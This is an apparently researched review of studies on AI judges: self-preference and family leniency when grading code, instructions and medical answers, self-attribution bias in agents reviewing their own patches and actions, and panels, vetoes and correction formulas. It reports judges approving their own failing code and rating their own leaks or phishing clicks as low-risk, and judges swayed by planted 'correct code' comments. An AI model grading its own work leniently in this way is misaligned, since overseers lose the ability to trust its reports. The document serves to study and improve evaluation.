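GPT-5's programs passed 94% of their tests. The few they failed may involve mistakes subtle enough to fool any judge, which would make the ratio high without any self-preference. The data support the idea that these mistakes are hard to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs on which the twelve judges together were less than 70% accurate, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, one of the weakest programmers.

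Pombal and colleagues first controlled for difficulty by sorting programs into bands by the judges' average accuracy on them and recalculating the ratio within each band. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 and 15 in two hard bands (50–60% and 60–70% accuracy) and 7 in the next band. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 and 2.0 in those two hard bands, neither clearly above 1. The bands are a crude measure of difficulty, though, because they reflect all the tests on a program. A program that passes 29 tests and fails one in a way that no judge notices is counted as easy.

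The second control uses only tests that GPT-5 and one other model both failed. GPT-5 approved its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison uses only 200 to 250 tests, so the estimates are rough, but even the lowest confidence limit is about 3 times. The method resembles the swap control in the 2026 re-test and has the same weakness, which is that one model's mistake may be easier to see than the other's.

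So difficulty probably accounts for part of the 20, but GPT-5 still seems to be several times more lenient with its own code.

The researchers also tested two explanations from the earlier experiments, recognition and familiarity, on the nine open models. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it failed to recognize. Familiarity explained less of the effect. Among the quarter of programs most predictable to the judge, the judge's own programs still had a ratio of 1.48.

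### Instructions and medical advice

The IFEval results are weaker. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only those for Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) were significantly so. One reason is that there were few failures to judge. GPT-5, for example, failed only 32 requirements and approved 7 of those failures, so its ratio of 1.47 has a wide interval, from 0.48 to 2.53.

Another reason is that no false acceptance rate can exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the rate on unrelated models' work. Gemma 3 4B approved 96% of unrelated models' IFEval failures, so its ratio couldn't have been higher than 1.04 however much it favored its own work.

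This also makes changes in the ratio hard to interpret. When the researchers raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning setting from the default to high, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio worsened from 0.98 to 1.63. A judge can become more accurate overall and still get a worse ratio if it corrects more of its mistakes about other models' work than about its own.

HealthBench has no answer key, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges from different model families as the reference. Here they also measured how much each judge shifted each model's total score, after subtracting the judge's general strictness. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points on a 100-point scale, enough to change the order of closely matched models, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Not all of Gemma's extra points reflect self-preference, because four judges from the Llama and Qwen families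 also overrated it, by 3 to 5 points.

Some judges were stricter with themselves. Llama 4 Maverick had a HealthBench ratio of 0.71, Llama 4 Scout 0.80 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.90. The difficulty problem could push these ratios down, because a weak model's failures may be unusually obvious. When the researchers compared each judge only with unrelated models of similar quality, Claude Haiku's ratio rose to 1.13, while the two Llama ratios hardly changed. GPT-5's fell from 1.54 to 1.38.

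Written criteria don't seem to reduce self-preference in newer judges either. In Ansari and colleagues' study of physicians' questions, judges scored answers on five broad criteria before ranking them, and they ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than other judges did. When the researchers removed the criteria for a sample of 100 questions and asked only for a ranking by overall quality, the difference was 1.26 places.

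### Leniency toward relatives

Pombal and colleagues measure family preference with the same ratio, but replace the judge's own failures with those of its relatives. They report a family ratio of 11.9 for GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench. That figure appears to include GPT-5's own work, although their definition excludes it. GPT-5's only relative in the study is GPT-oss-120B. Counting all failed tests, GPT-5 approved its own failures 5.49 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's. Its ratio for its own failures is 20.15, so its ratio for GPT-oss-120B should be 20.15 / 5.49, or about 3.7. The average of 3.7 and 20.15 is 11.9, which matches the reported family ratio.

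At 3.7, GPT-5 would have approved about 7% of GPT-oss-120B's failures, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models. The family effect is still sizable, but much smaller than the published one.

With the same correction, GPT-oss-120B as judge approved about 40% of GPT-5's failures (30% if the published figure is right) but only 20% of its own. A bias toward related models doesn't easily explain why a judge would be more lenient with a related model than with itself. More likely, GPT-5's failures are harder to spot, at least for a model from the same developer.

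The evidence from agents is similarly ambiguous. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had seven models handle simulated customer complaints. Four of them also judged the conversations, scoring how well the agent treated the customer, how well it ran the process and how suitable the remedy was. Because some judges are stricter than others, they standardized each judge's scores by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then subtracted the average standardized score that the other three judges gave the same conversation.

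All four judges gave their largest advantage to the agent that ran on the same model as they did, which is evidence of self-preference. The advantages were 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only GPT-5 also judged agents that ran on other models from its own family. It gave GPT-4o no significant advantage and scored GPT-4o mini lower than the other judges did.

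The effects barely changed the top of the ranking. All four judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, put GPT-5 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second. The advantages measure each judge's disagreement with the other three, so they can't show which judge was right.

*CAREBench* (2026) tests models' replies in situations that pose risks to children, using models from the tested families as judges. It compares the failure rates that each judge produced and reports no strong pattern of judges favoring their own family, but it gives no statistical test for this.

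Ansari and colleagues found an advantage of 1.27 places for newer families, but their family average includes each judge's ranking of itself. Awuni and colleagues' measurement of the family advantage in older models is better evidence, because none of their judges saw its own answers.

### Are more capable models fairer?

If self-preference were simply a mistake, better models might make it less often. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested this on 20 models with 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated answers to the same request as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

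Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models. It judged every pair in both orders, and a vote for its own answer counted only if it chose that answer both times. As a baseline, the same model compared equally good answers by two other models, one of which the researchers had designated in advance as the target. The bias is the rate of consistent votes for its own answers minus the rate of consistent votes for the target's.

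LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three had a bias close to zero.

Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to judge predicted its bias. In a separate test with pairs of clearly unequal answers, 13 models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of those 13 favored themselves by more than 8 points, four favored others by more than 8, and three fell in between.

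Two models decided which answers counted as equally good, and a judge may have sound reasons to disagree with them. Some of the capability scores also look suspect. Kimi K2 Thinking, a large reasoning model, picked the clearly better answer only 51% of the time. It may have had trouble with the required one-letter reply, so that score is weak evidence about its judgment.

A model's self-preference may vary with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked down its own answers in this study, but it approved its own failed code tests 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models. A team choosing a judge therefore can't rely on a bias figure from a different kind of task.

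Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs only a new prompt. The judge chooses the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins most of the five is the winner. In four models that strongly favored themselves, this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. The bias fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat and by much less, on average, in the other three.

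### Panels of judges from several families

The other common remedy is to let judges from different developers vote. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest judge in each of their five families and took the majority verdict. They then calculated the panel's ratio for each member's work, dividing its false acceptance rate on that member's failures by its rate on failures from outside the member's family. On LiveCodeBench, the results were:

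| Panel member | Tests its programs passed | Ratio when judging alone | Panel's ratio for its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 83% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 1.3 | 0.48 |

The large fall in the ratio, from 20.2 to 4.2, doesn't show that the panel approved less bad work, because a ratio also falls when its denominator rises. GPT-5 alone approved under 2% of unrelated models' failures, while two other panel members, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick, each approved more than half of those they judged. Their votes could easily have made the panel worse than GPT-5 at checking other models' code.

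The remaining 4.2 may not be self-preference either. GPT-5 has only one vote in five, so at least two other judges had to approve each of its failures that got through. The panel's ratios also roughly follow how well the models program, with the strongest at the top and the two weakest at the bottom, as one would expect if strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. This pattern means Gemma 3 27B's drop from 1.03 to 0.41 isn't an improvement in fairness, although Pombal and colleagues count it as a reduction in self-preference.

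On IFEval, the panel was at least as accurate as its individual members, but none of the reductions in the ratio was significant by itself.

The regression that Pombal and colleagues cite doesn't support their claim that panels help mainly because they include accurate judges. It covers 2,497 possible panels, but it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, and more accurate members raise that average.

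Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. The five judges agreed more often than chance even on requirements that all twelve models had failed. Any approval of those requirements is an error, so the judges tended to be wrong about the same cases. A majority vote lets a failure through whenever three of the five judges miss it, while a rule that lets any one judge veto an approval stops the failure unless all five miss it.

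Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings toward the consensus of a panel. Before the adjustment, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. Some narrowing was guaranteed because the method trains for agreement, but the correlation with human rankings also rose, from 0.65 to 0.81. The judges were older models such as GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, such as one toward long answers.

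The choice of panel members can also change which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across four model families with panels in which one judge came from the same family as one of the two candidates. The winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference doesn't explain all of those changes, since removing any one family from the balanced panel also changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

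## How a verdict changes when the model takes the work for its own

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly gave judges unlabeled work in a new conversation. But an agent often checks its own work in the same conversation where it did the work, so the record shows it as the author. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this alone makes the verdict more favorable. The paper defines self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate the same work as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Because the work stays the same, its quality and style can't explain a difference in the ratings.

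### Three ways to present one patch

A conversation with a language model is a text divided into turns. User turns contain what people or programs send to the model, and assistant turns contain its replies. Whoever runs the model can also insert text into an assistant turn, where it looks as if the model wrote it.

The researchers compared three formats. For a patch (a proposed change to a program), they work like this:

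- **Same turn.** One request asks the model to write a patch and rate it, and the model does both in a single reply.
- **Later turn.** The patch is in an assistant turn, and the next user turn asks the model to rate it.
- **Fresh context.** A new conversation starts with a user turn that contains the patch and asks for a rating.

The bias is the difference between the rating in either of the first two formats and the rating in a fresh context. Separately, the researchers varied whether the work really came from the judge itself, another model or a person.

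The study tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. In one task, the models fixed real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench and rated the patches for correctness from 0 to 10. The benchmark's tests determined whether the patches were in fact correct. In another task, the models rated the risk of patches with known security holes and decided whether to approve them. The remaining agent tasks involved using a computer, for example to follow links in emails or forward confidential documents. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

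### Worse at spotting bad patches

In a fresh context, ratings separated passing patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the judge rated its own patches in the same turn and to 0.92 when it rated them in a later turn. This means the judge rated a failing patch above a passing one in about 1 of every 100 pairs in a fresh context, 11 in the same turn and 8 in a later turn, counting ties as half.

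The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones. If all the ratings had risen by the same amount, the order of the patches and the AUROC would have stayed the same. Part of the reason for the uneven rise may be the scale, since a good patch that already has a 9 can gain only one point.

The effect also changed decisions. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as the judge's own. Every patch in that set was insecure, so every approval was an error. The increase was largest in the later-turn format, although the same-turn format had distorted the correctness ratings more.

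In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias when Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget on the risk ratings. Long reasoning did weaken it in some cases. They suggest this happened because the final conversation leaves out the reasoning that led to the patch, so it resembles the model's original work less closely.

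In the earlier experiments, a judge often approved its own wrong answer because it didn't know the right one. The errors here have a different cause, since the same model could identify the bad patch in a fresh context. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar gap on math problems. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. Words such as "But" or "However" prompted more corrections, which also suggests that the models had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it.

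There is some reason to doubt the near-perfect baseline, though. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Self-Attribution Bias* noticed that almost all the judges seemed to rate GPT-5's patches slightly below those of the much weaker GPT-5-nano, which would be surprising if the judges could tell good patches from bad ones so well. Khullar and colleagues also tested only short tasks, not long agent runs in which a model may have made hundreds of tool calls before it reviews the result.

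### Why tests on other models' work miss the bias

When the researchers presented another model's patch as the judge's own, the ratings usually changed much less. The format was the same in both cases, so it can't be the whole explanation. They infer that the judge somehow recognizes work it has just produced.

Some independent evidence suggests that models recognize their own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how confidently models predict the next token while reading different texts. Each of five models was more confident when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. In a closer study of Llama 3.1 70B, this difference was largest when the text was in the assistant turn. Self-attribution bias is also strongest when the text is the model's own and appears in the assistant turn, but Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't test whether the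 extra confidence makes a judge more lenient.

Recognition can't explain every case. Khullar and colleagues also used 200 prepared computer-use scenarios in which the judge hadn't chosen any of the actions. The judge still rated the actions more favorably when the conversation presented them as its own. On prepared essays and factual questions, the effect was weaker and differed between models.

Testing a reviewer before using it can therefore overstate how well it judges its own work. The convenient method is to have the reviewer rate a set of patches with known results, often from other models. In the code task, a judge tested this way had an AUROC of 0.99 even in the same-turn and later-turn formats. On its own new patches, its AUROC was 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the later-turn format.

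The pass mark would also be too low. Suppose a test set contains 20 failing patches, and the reviewer gives ten of them a 3, six a 5 and four a 6. With a pass mark of 7, it rejects all 20. If it later rates its own failing patches two points higher, the scores become ten 5s, six 7s and four 8s, and half the patches pass. To find this out in advance, the team has to test the reviewer on work the reviewer has just produced, in the format it will use in practice.

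The study is inconsistent about which models produced the AUROC figures. In the text, Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge throughout, but in a chart caption, GPT-5 judges its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 judges GPT-5's code. If the caption is right, the change of judge could explain part of the gap between the AUROC for other models' work and for the judge's own. It wouldn't explain the fall from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.89 in the same turn, because the judge and the author are the same in both cases.

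### Telling a judge that the work is its own

Khullar and colleagues also showed judges insecure patches in a fresh context, attributing them to the judge itself or to another model, or leaving the author unstated. Each judge's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from the structure of the conversation and that stated authorship has little effect.

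Chae and colleagues found that stated authorship does matter. In their experiment, described earlier, ten models judged selections from a fixed list of story elements, so they had no writing style to recognize. The models scored each selection three times from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on each other, and whether the story would be worth telling.

In the first experiment, the judges didn't know who had made the selections. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 1.09 points more than it gave the others, and GPT-5.5 gave its own 0.86 more, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 0.67 less. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly, so these gaps partly reflect quality. The researchers therefore fitted this model to the scores:

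score = β₀ + β·self + judge + selector + selection

"Self" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 if it didn't. The last three terms account for how strict the judge is, how good the selecting model's choices generally are, and anything particular to one selection, so β measures self-preference.

With all ten judges, β was 0.181 points, a statistically significant preference. The near-zero average mentioned earlier appeared only when the researchers excluded the two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Excluding them is reasonable, because a judge that scores everything alike will seem to favor itself if other judges rate its selections low. But a result that depends on dropping two of ten judges needs a further check, and the researchers ran one that kept all ten and let the effect differ between them. The average was again 0.181, but its confidence interval ran from −0.08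 to 0.44, so it was no longer significant. The individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The experiment therefore found no reliable self-preference on average, but individual judges may still favor their own selections or mark them down.

In the second experiment, the researchers added labels. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs of one selection by the judge and one by another model, to which the judge had given nearly equal scores in the blind round. The judge then scored every selection separately under each of two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Half of the labels were therefore false. The average scores were:

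| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges gave higher scores to work labeled "your own". The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, and who actually wrote the work made almost no difference.

Compared with the blind round, the label "your own" raised scores by about 0.15 points on average across the ten judges, and "another language model" lowered them by about 0.28. Roughly two thirds of the gap is therefore a penalty for work labelled as another model's. The split varied by judge. Claude Opus 4.7 changed its scores mainly by raising them for work labelled as its own, whereas GPT-5.5 mainly lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

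Chae and colleagues had a separate model rewrite 90 research proposals in a uniform style, then repeated the labeling test on them. On a ten-point scale, the "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. The label shifted story scores by 7% of the scale's range and overall proposal scores by 2%. In the code study, the averages typically stayed within a half-point band, which is 5% of the range, so a label effect as large as the one on the proposals could fit within it. Khullar and colleagues compared the labels with the conversation's format, whose much larger effect makes such a shift look negligible. Chae and colleagues didn't vary the format, so their experiments can't show whether the label or the format has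 more influence.

The tasks also differ. A security hole is a definite fault, while the value of a set of story elements is a matter of taste, and a label may influence the judge more when the work itself offers less evidence of its quality. The results for proposals partly fit this idea, since "your own" significantly lowered the score only for feasibility, the criterion closest to whether something will work.

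But labels can also matter when there is a right answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer multiple-choice questions. After each correct answer, they showed the model an argument it had written earlier, on request, for a wrong option. The models abandoned their correct answers 48.7% of the time on average, and about 7 percentage points more often when a note told them the argument was their own.

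The note most affected models that were neither very firm nor very easily swayed. It added 18.7 points for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which had given way 64% of the time without it. It added only 0.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which had already given way 97% of the time, and 2.9 points for the firmest model, Qwen3.5-35B. But firmness doesn't fully predict the effect. GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 26B were about equally firm, yet the note added 7.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 0.9 for Gemma. If a label mostly tips close decisions, it could change many yes-or-no verdicts while barely moving an average rating.

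An authorship label might also matter more when it contradicts the conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small and now old model, about the latitudes of cities and then let it revise its answers. It changed 32.5% of them when its first answer was hidden and only 13.1% when the answer was visible. In a further test, they told the model that the first answer had come from another model. It then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, so seeing the answer no longer made the model less likely to change it. Khullar and colleagues tested their labels only in a fresh context, where this effect of seeing its own earlier answer was already absent.

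### What a fresh context fixes, and what it leaves

The practical remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation, along with whatever the judge needs to check it, and ask for the verdict there without naming an author. Labeling the work as another model's would probably make the judge stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. Chae and colleagues found that this label also lowered the scores of selections that the judge had judged favorably. A new conversation takes somewhat more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse the model's earlier processing of the text.

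Self-attribution bias is measured against a model's ratings in a fresh context, so a fresh context removes it by definition, but other kinds of self-preference may remain. The LessWrong post on *Self-Attribution Bias* reports very little extra leniency toward the judge's own patches in a fresh context, but Pombal and colleagues found that judges were more lenient toward their own failures in code, even among the programs most predictable to them. The results may differ because the post compares average ratings across all patches, and a model that rarely fails can have a normal average and still be very lenient toward its few failures.

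Newer judges still differ in how they treat their own work. Ansari and colleagues extended their medical test to conversations of up to eight turns and found that self-preference generally persisted, but Claude Opus scored its own work more harshly than outside judges did.

The direct evidence that a fresh context helps a reviewer find more errors is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then looked for errors, either in the original session or in a new one. A review in a new session had an F1 of 28.6% for finding the planted errors, clearly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which wasn't significantly different from the new session.

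An earlier version of the paper also reported a clear advantage over the single review. Song withdrew that claim after finding one run whose records couldn't be verified. Another weakness of the comparison is that the reviews in new sessions were in English and those in the original session were in Korean. The test may also understate the benefit, because the planted errors weren't the model's own mistakes and self-attribution bias is usually weaker for work the judge didn't produce. Even so, the reviews in new sessions found only 27% of the planted errors.

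A new session can also help by looking at other parts of the work. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol spent 8.2 hours building a program to match an existing one. When the researchers resumed that session, it used 52 of its next 55 comparisons to check syntax highlighting, although only one of the 173 failing tests concerned the highlighting of programming languages. New sessions that started from the same code checked many features and passed more tests within half an hour. On two other projects, though, a new session's early lead was only about half a point.

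A fresh context also can't give a model knowledge or skill it lacks. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models their own solutions to 116 programming problems in a separate call and asked for corrected versions, without letting them run the code. GPT-5.5 had failed 33 problems. Its review fixed 21 of those programs and broke 6 that had worked. Claude Opus 4.7 had failed only 10. Its review fixed 3 and broke 3, so seven of the original failures remained and the total was still 10.

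## Approving fluent but wrong work: feedback on student programs

A judge in a fresh context may still approve bad work, whoever wrote it. In an early report of this leniency, Thakur and colleagues (2024) found that most of their judges tended to mark doubtful cases "correct". *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured it on a task with no answer key, explaining to beginners what is wrong with their programs.

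Fourteen models each corrected 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments, and commented on the mistakes, usually about particular lines. All fourteen then judged every model's comments, including their own. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, the corrected version, the test results and the comments. It had to list the student's mistakes, work out what the correction changed, and mark each comment valid or invalid, with a reason.

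Human experts labeled the comments from six of the models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A comment was valid if it identified a mistake, suggested an improvement or explained the code. It was invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that the student hadn't written. Of the 5,973 comments, 453 (about 7.5%) were invalid.

### High accuracy with few faults caught

Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. All fourteen judges rejected the same 2% of the invalid comments, and more than a quarter were not rejected by any judge.

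Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other judge, but approved only 83.8% of the valid ones, fewer than any other. The table below applies these rates to 1,000 comments, of which 925 are valid and 75 invalid. The second row uses typical rates of 96% for approving valid comments and 25% for rejecting invalid ones.

| Judge | Invalid comments approved | Valid comments rejected | Accuracy |
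|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 75 | 0 | 92.5% |
| Typical judge | 56 | 37 | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 | 150 | 81.5% |

A team that chose its judge by accuracy would pick the one that catches no invalid comments and would rank Gemini 2.5 Pro last. The typical judge's approval also adds very little information. Of all the comments, 92.5% are valid, compared with 94% of those the typical judge approves.

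### Working back from the approval rate

Teams often use a judge's approval rate as an estimate of how good a model's work is. If g is the true share of good work, approvals come from two sources. The judge approves good work at its true positive rate (TPR), which contributes g·TPR. It approves bad work at one minus its true negative rate (TNR), which contributes (1 − g)·(1 − TNR). The approval rate P is the sum:

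P = g·TPR + (1 − g)·(1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms that contain g gives P = (1 − TNR) + g·(TPR + TNR − 1), and solving for g gives:

g = (P + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists have used the same correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

If a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% approves 92% of a new model's comments, then g = (0.92 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.21, or about 81%. The approval rate overstates the model's quality by about 11 points.

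An approval rate can also be too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge's approval rate is too high when g, the true share of valid comments, is below (1 − TNR) / [(1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR)], and too low when g is above it. For the typical judge this threshold is 95%, so its approval rate is too high for nearly every model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the threshold is 74%, so its approval rate would be too low for all six labeled models. The largest error by any single judge in the feedback study was an underestimate. That judge approved only 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments, while experts found 92.8% valid.

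When a judge is weak, small changes in its approval rate can greatly change the corrected estimate. The typical judge would approve 75% of the comments of a model that got everything wrong and 96% of those of a model that got everything right, a difference of only 21 points. If it had approved 94% of the new model's comments instead of 92%, the estimate of g would have risen from 81% to 90%. In a small sample, a few unusual verdicts can shift the approval rate by that much.

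The formula also assumes that the judge's two rates are the same for every author. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which they differ. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of rates made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind.

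Self-preference makes a judge's error rate depend on whose work it is judging. GPT-5 correctly rejected 62% of its own programs that failed their tests and about 98% of the failing programs written by unrelated models, so no single true negative rate would correct its verdicts on both.

### Votes, vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues compared three ways of improving on a single judge. One was a majority vote, in which a comment passes if at least eight of the fourteen judges approve it. The vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because it takes seven rejections to stop a comment and most judges seldom reject anything.

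Letting any four of the fourteen judges veto a comment works better. The true negative rate rises to 30.9%, and the true positive rate is still 95.5%. If each judge independently caught a quarter of the invalid comments, four or more judges would reject about 48% of them. The much lower actual rate suggests that the judges miss the same comments. Even with the veto, 69% of the invalid comments pass, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro let through on its own.

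Studies of other tasks also found that adding judges helps only a little. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) measured how well judges told faulty runs from sound ones. The best single judge scored 0.81, and six judges combined scored about 0.85. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) attributes the weak results of its juries to judges making the same errors.

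The third method, a regression, applies the approval formula to all 196 pairings of fourteen authors and fourteen judges. It searches for the values of g, TPR and TNR that best reproduce the observed approval rates, with a penalty for contradicting the experts' labels where those exist. Here are the largest errors in the estimated share of valid comments, in percentage points:

| Method | Largest error |
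|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, with missing verdicts | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairs | 4.8 |
| Veto by four judges, after repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression, no labeled models | 15.8 |
| Regression, five labeled models | 1.2 |

The repairs matter because 9.7% of the verdicts were initially missing or unreadable, and the majority vote counted a missing verdict as a vote against. The regression requires labels because a high approval rate can result from either good work or lenient judges.

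The figure of 1.2 is less impressive than it looks because fitting uses five of the six labeled models and leaves only one for testing. This makes 1.2 an average of single errors rather than the worst of several. Experts also had to spend about 200 hours labeling the five models that Jain and colleagues added to an existing set for GPT-4.

More important for a supervisor agent, the regression can estimate that 7% of a model's comments are invalid, but it doesn't identify which ones. The estimate is enough for choosing between models, but a supervisor deciding whether to accept one piece of work needs a judge that can spot the fault in it.

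### Other tasks and newer judges

The feedback study covers one task, and newer models have replaced all fourteen judges. *OSReward* (2026) found a similar imbalance in models that judge computer-use agents. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one overall and about two to one among the strongest judges, though GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku were stricter than most. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors by the best small judges were wrong approvals.

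But some judges of the same generation were strict on a different task. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave judges coding-contest submissions, half of them wrong, with all comments removed from the code. On Python, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 80.7% of the wrong programs and approved only 64.2% of the right ones. The same model was one of the fourteen judges of student feedback, where even the strictest judge rejected only 53.5% of the invalid feedback comments. So the same model can be lenient on one task and strict on another. The mistakes in the feedback may have been subtler, or judges may reject bare code more readily than a plausible explanation.

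### Changing the wording without changing the answer

Moon and colleagues tested whether superficial changes affect a verdict. Their simplest change was to put the comment "correct code" at the top of a program. This is how it changed two judges' verdicts on Python:

| | Right programs approved | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no comment | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
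| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no comment | 64.2% | 80.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "correct code" | 82.8% | 65.3% |

Both judges approved more programs, correct and incorrect alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became slightly more accurate because it had been too strict before, but it also approved many more incorrect programs. An agent's closing message often makes a similar claim about its own work.

Comments suggesting that an expert had written the code made little difference. Length did matter, at least for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose rejection rate for wrong programs fell from 63.5% to 46.7% when the researchers added eight unused functions. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges.

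For newer judges, the best evidence comes from questions about images. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had GPT-5.4 mini answer questions about medical scans, charts and misleading pictures. Fourteen judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then received the image, the question and the answer, with or without added text. The answer itself did not change.

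On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with a plain justification, and 28.6% with a step-by-step rationale. They also approved more of the right answers when given an explanation, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Explanations had the largest effect on the open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, however, rejected more wrong answers when they were given an explanation.

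The judges seem to respond to reasons that support the particular answer, and much less to polish. Generic filler that looked like an explanation made them slightly stricter, and an explanation copied from a different question made them much stricter. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, worked no better than a plain justification. Techniques whose wording three models rated as more persuasive didn't lead to more wrong approvals than the rest.

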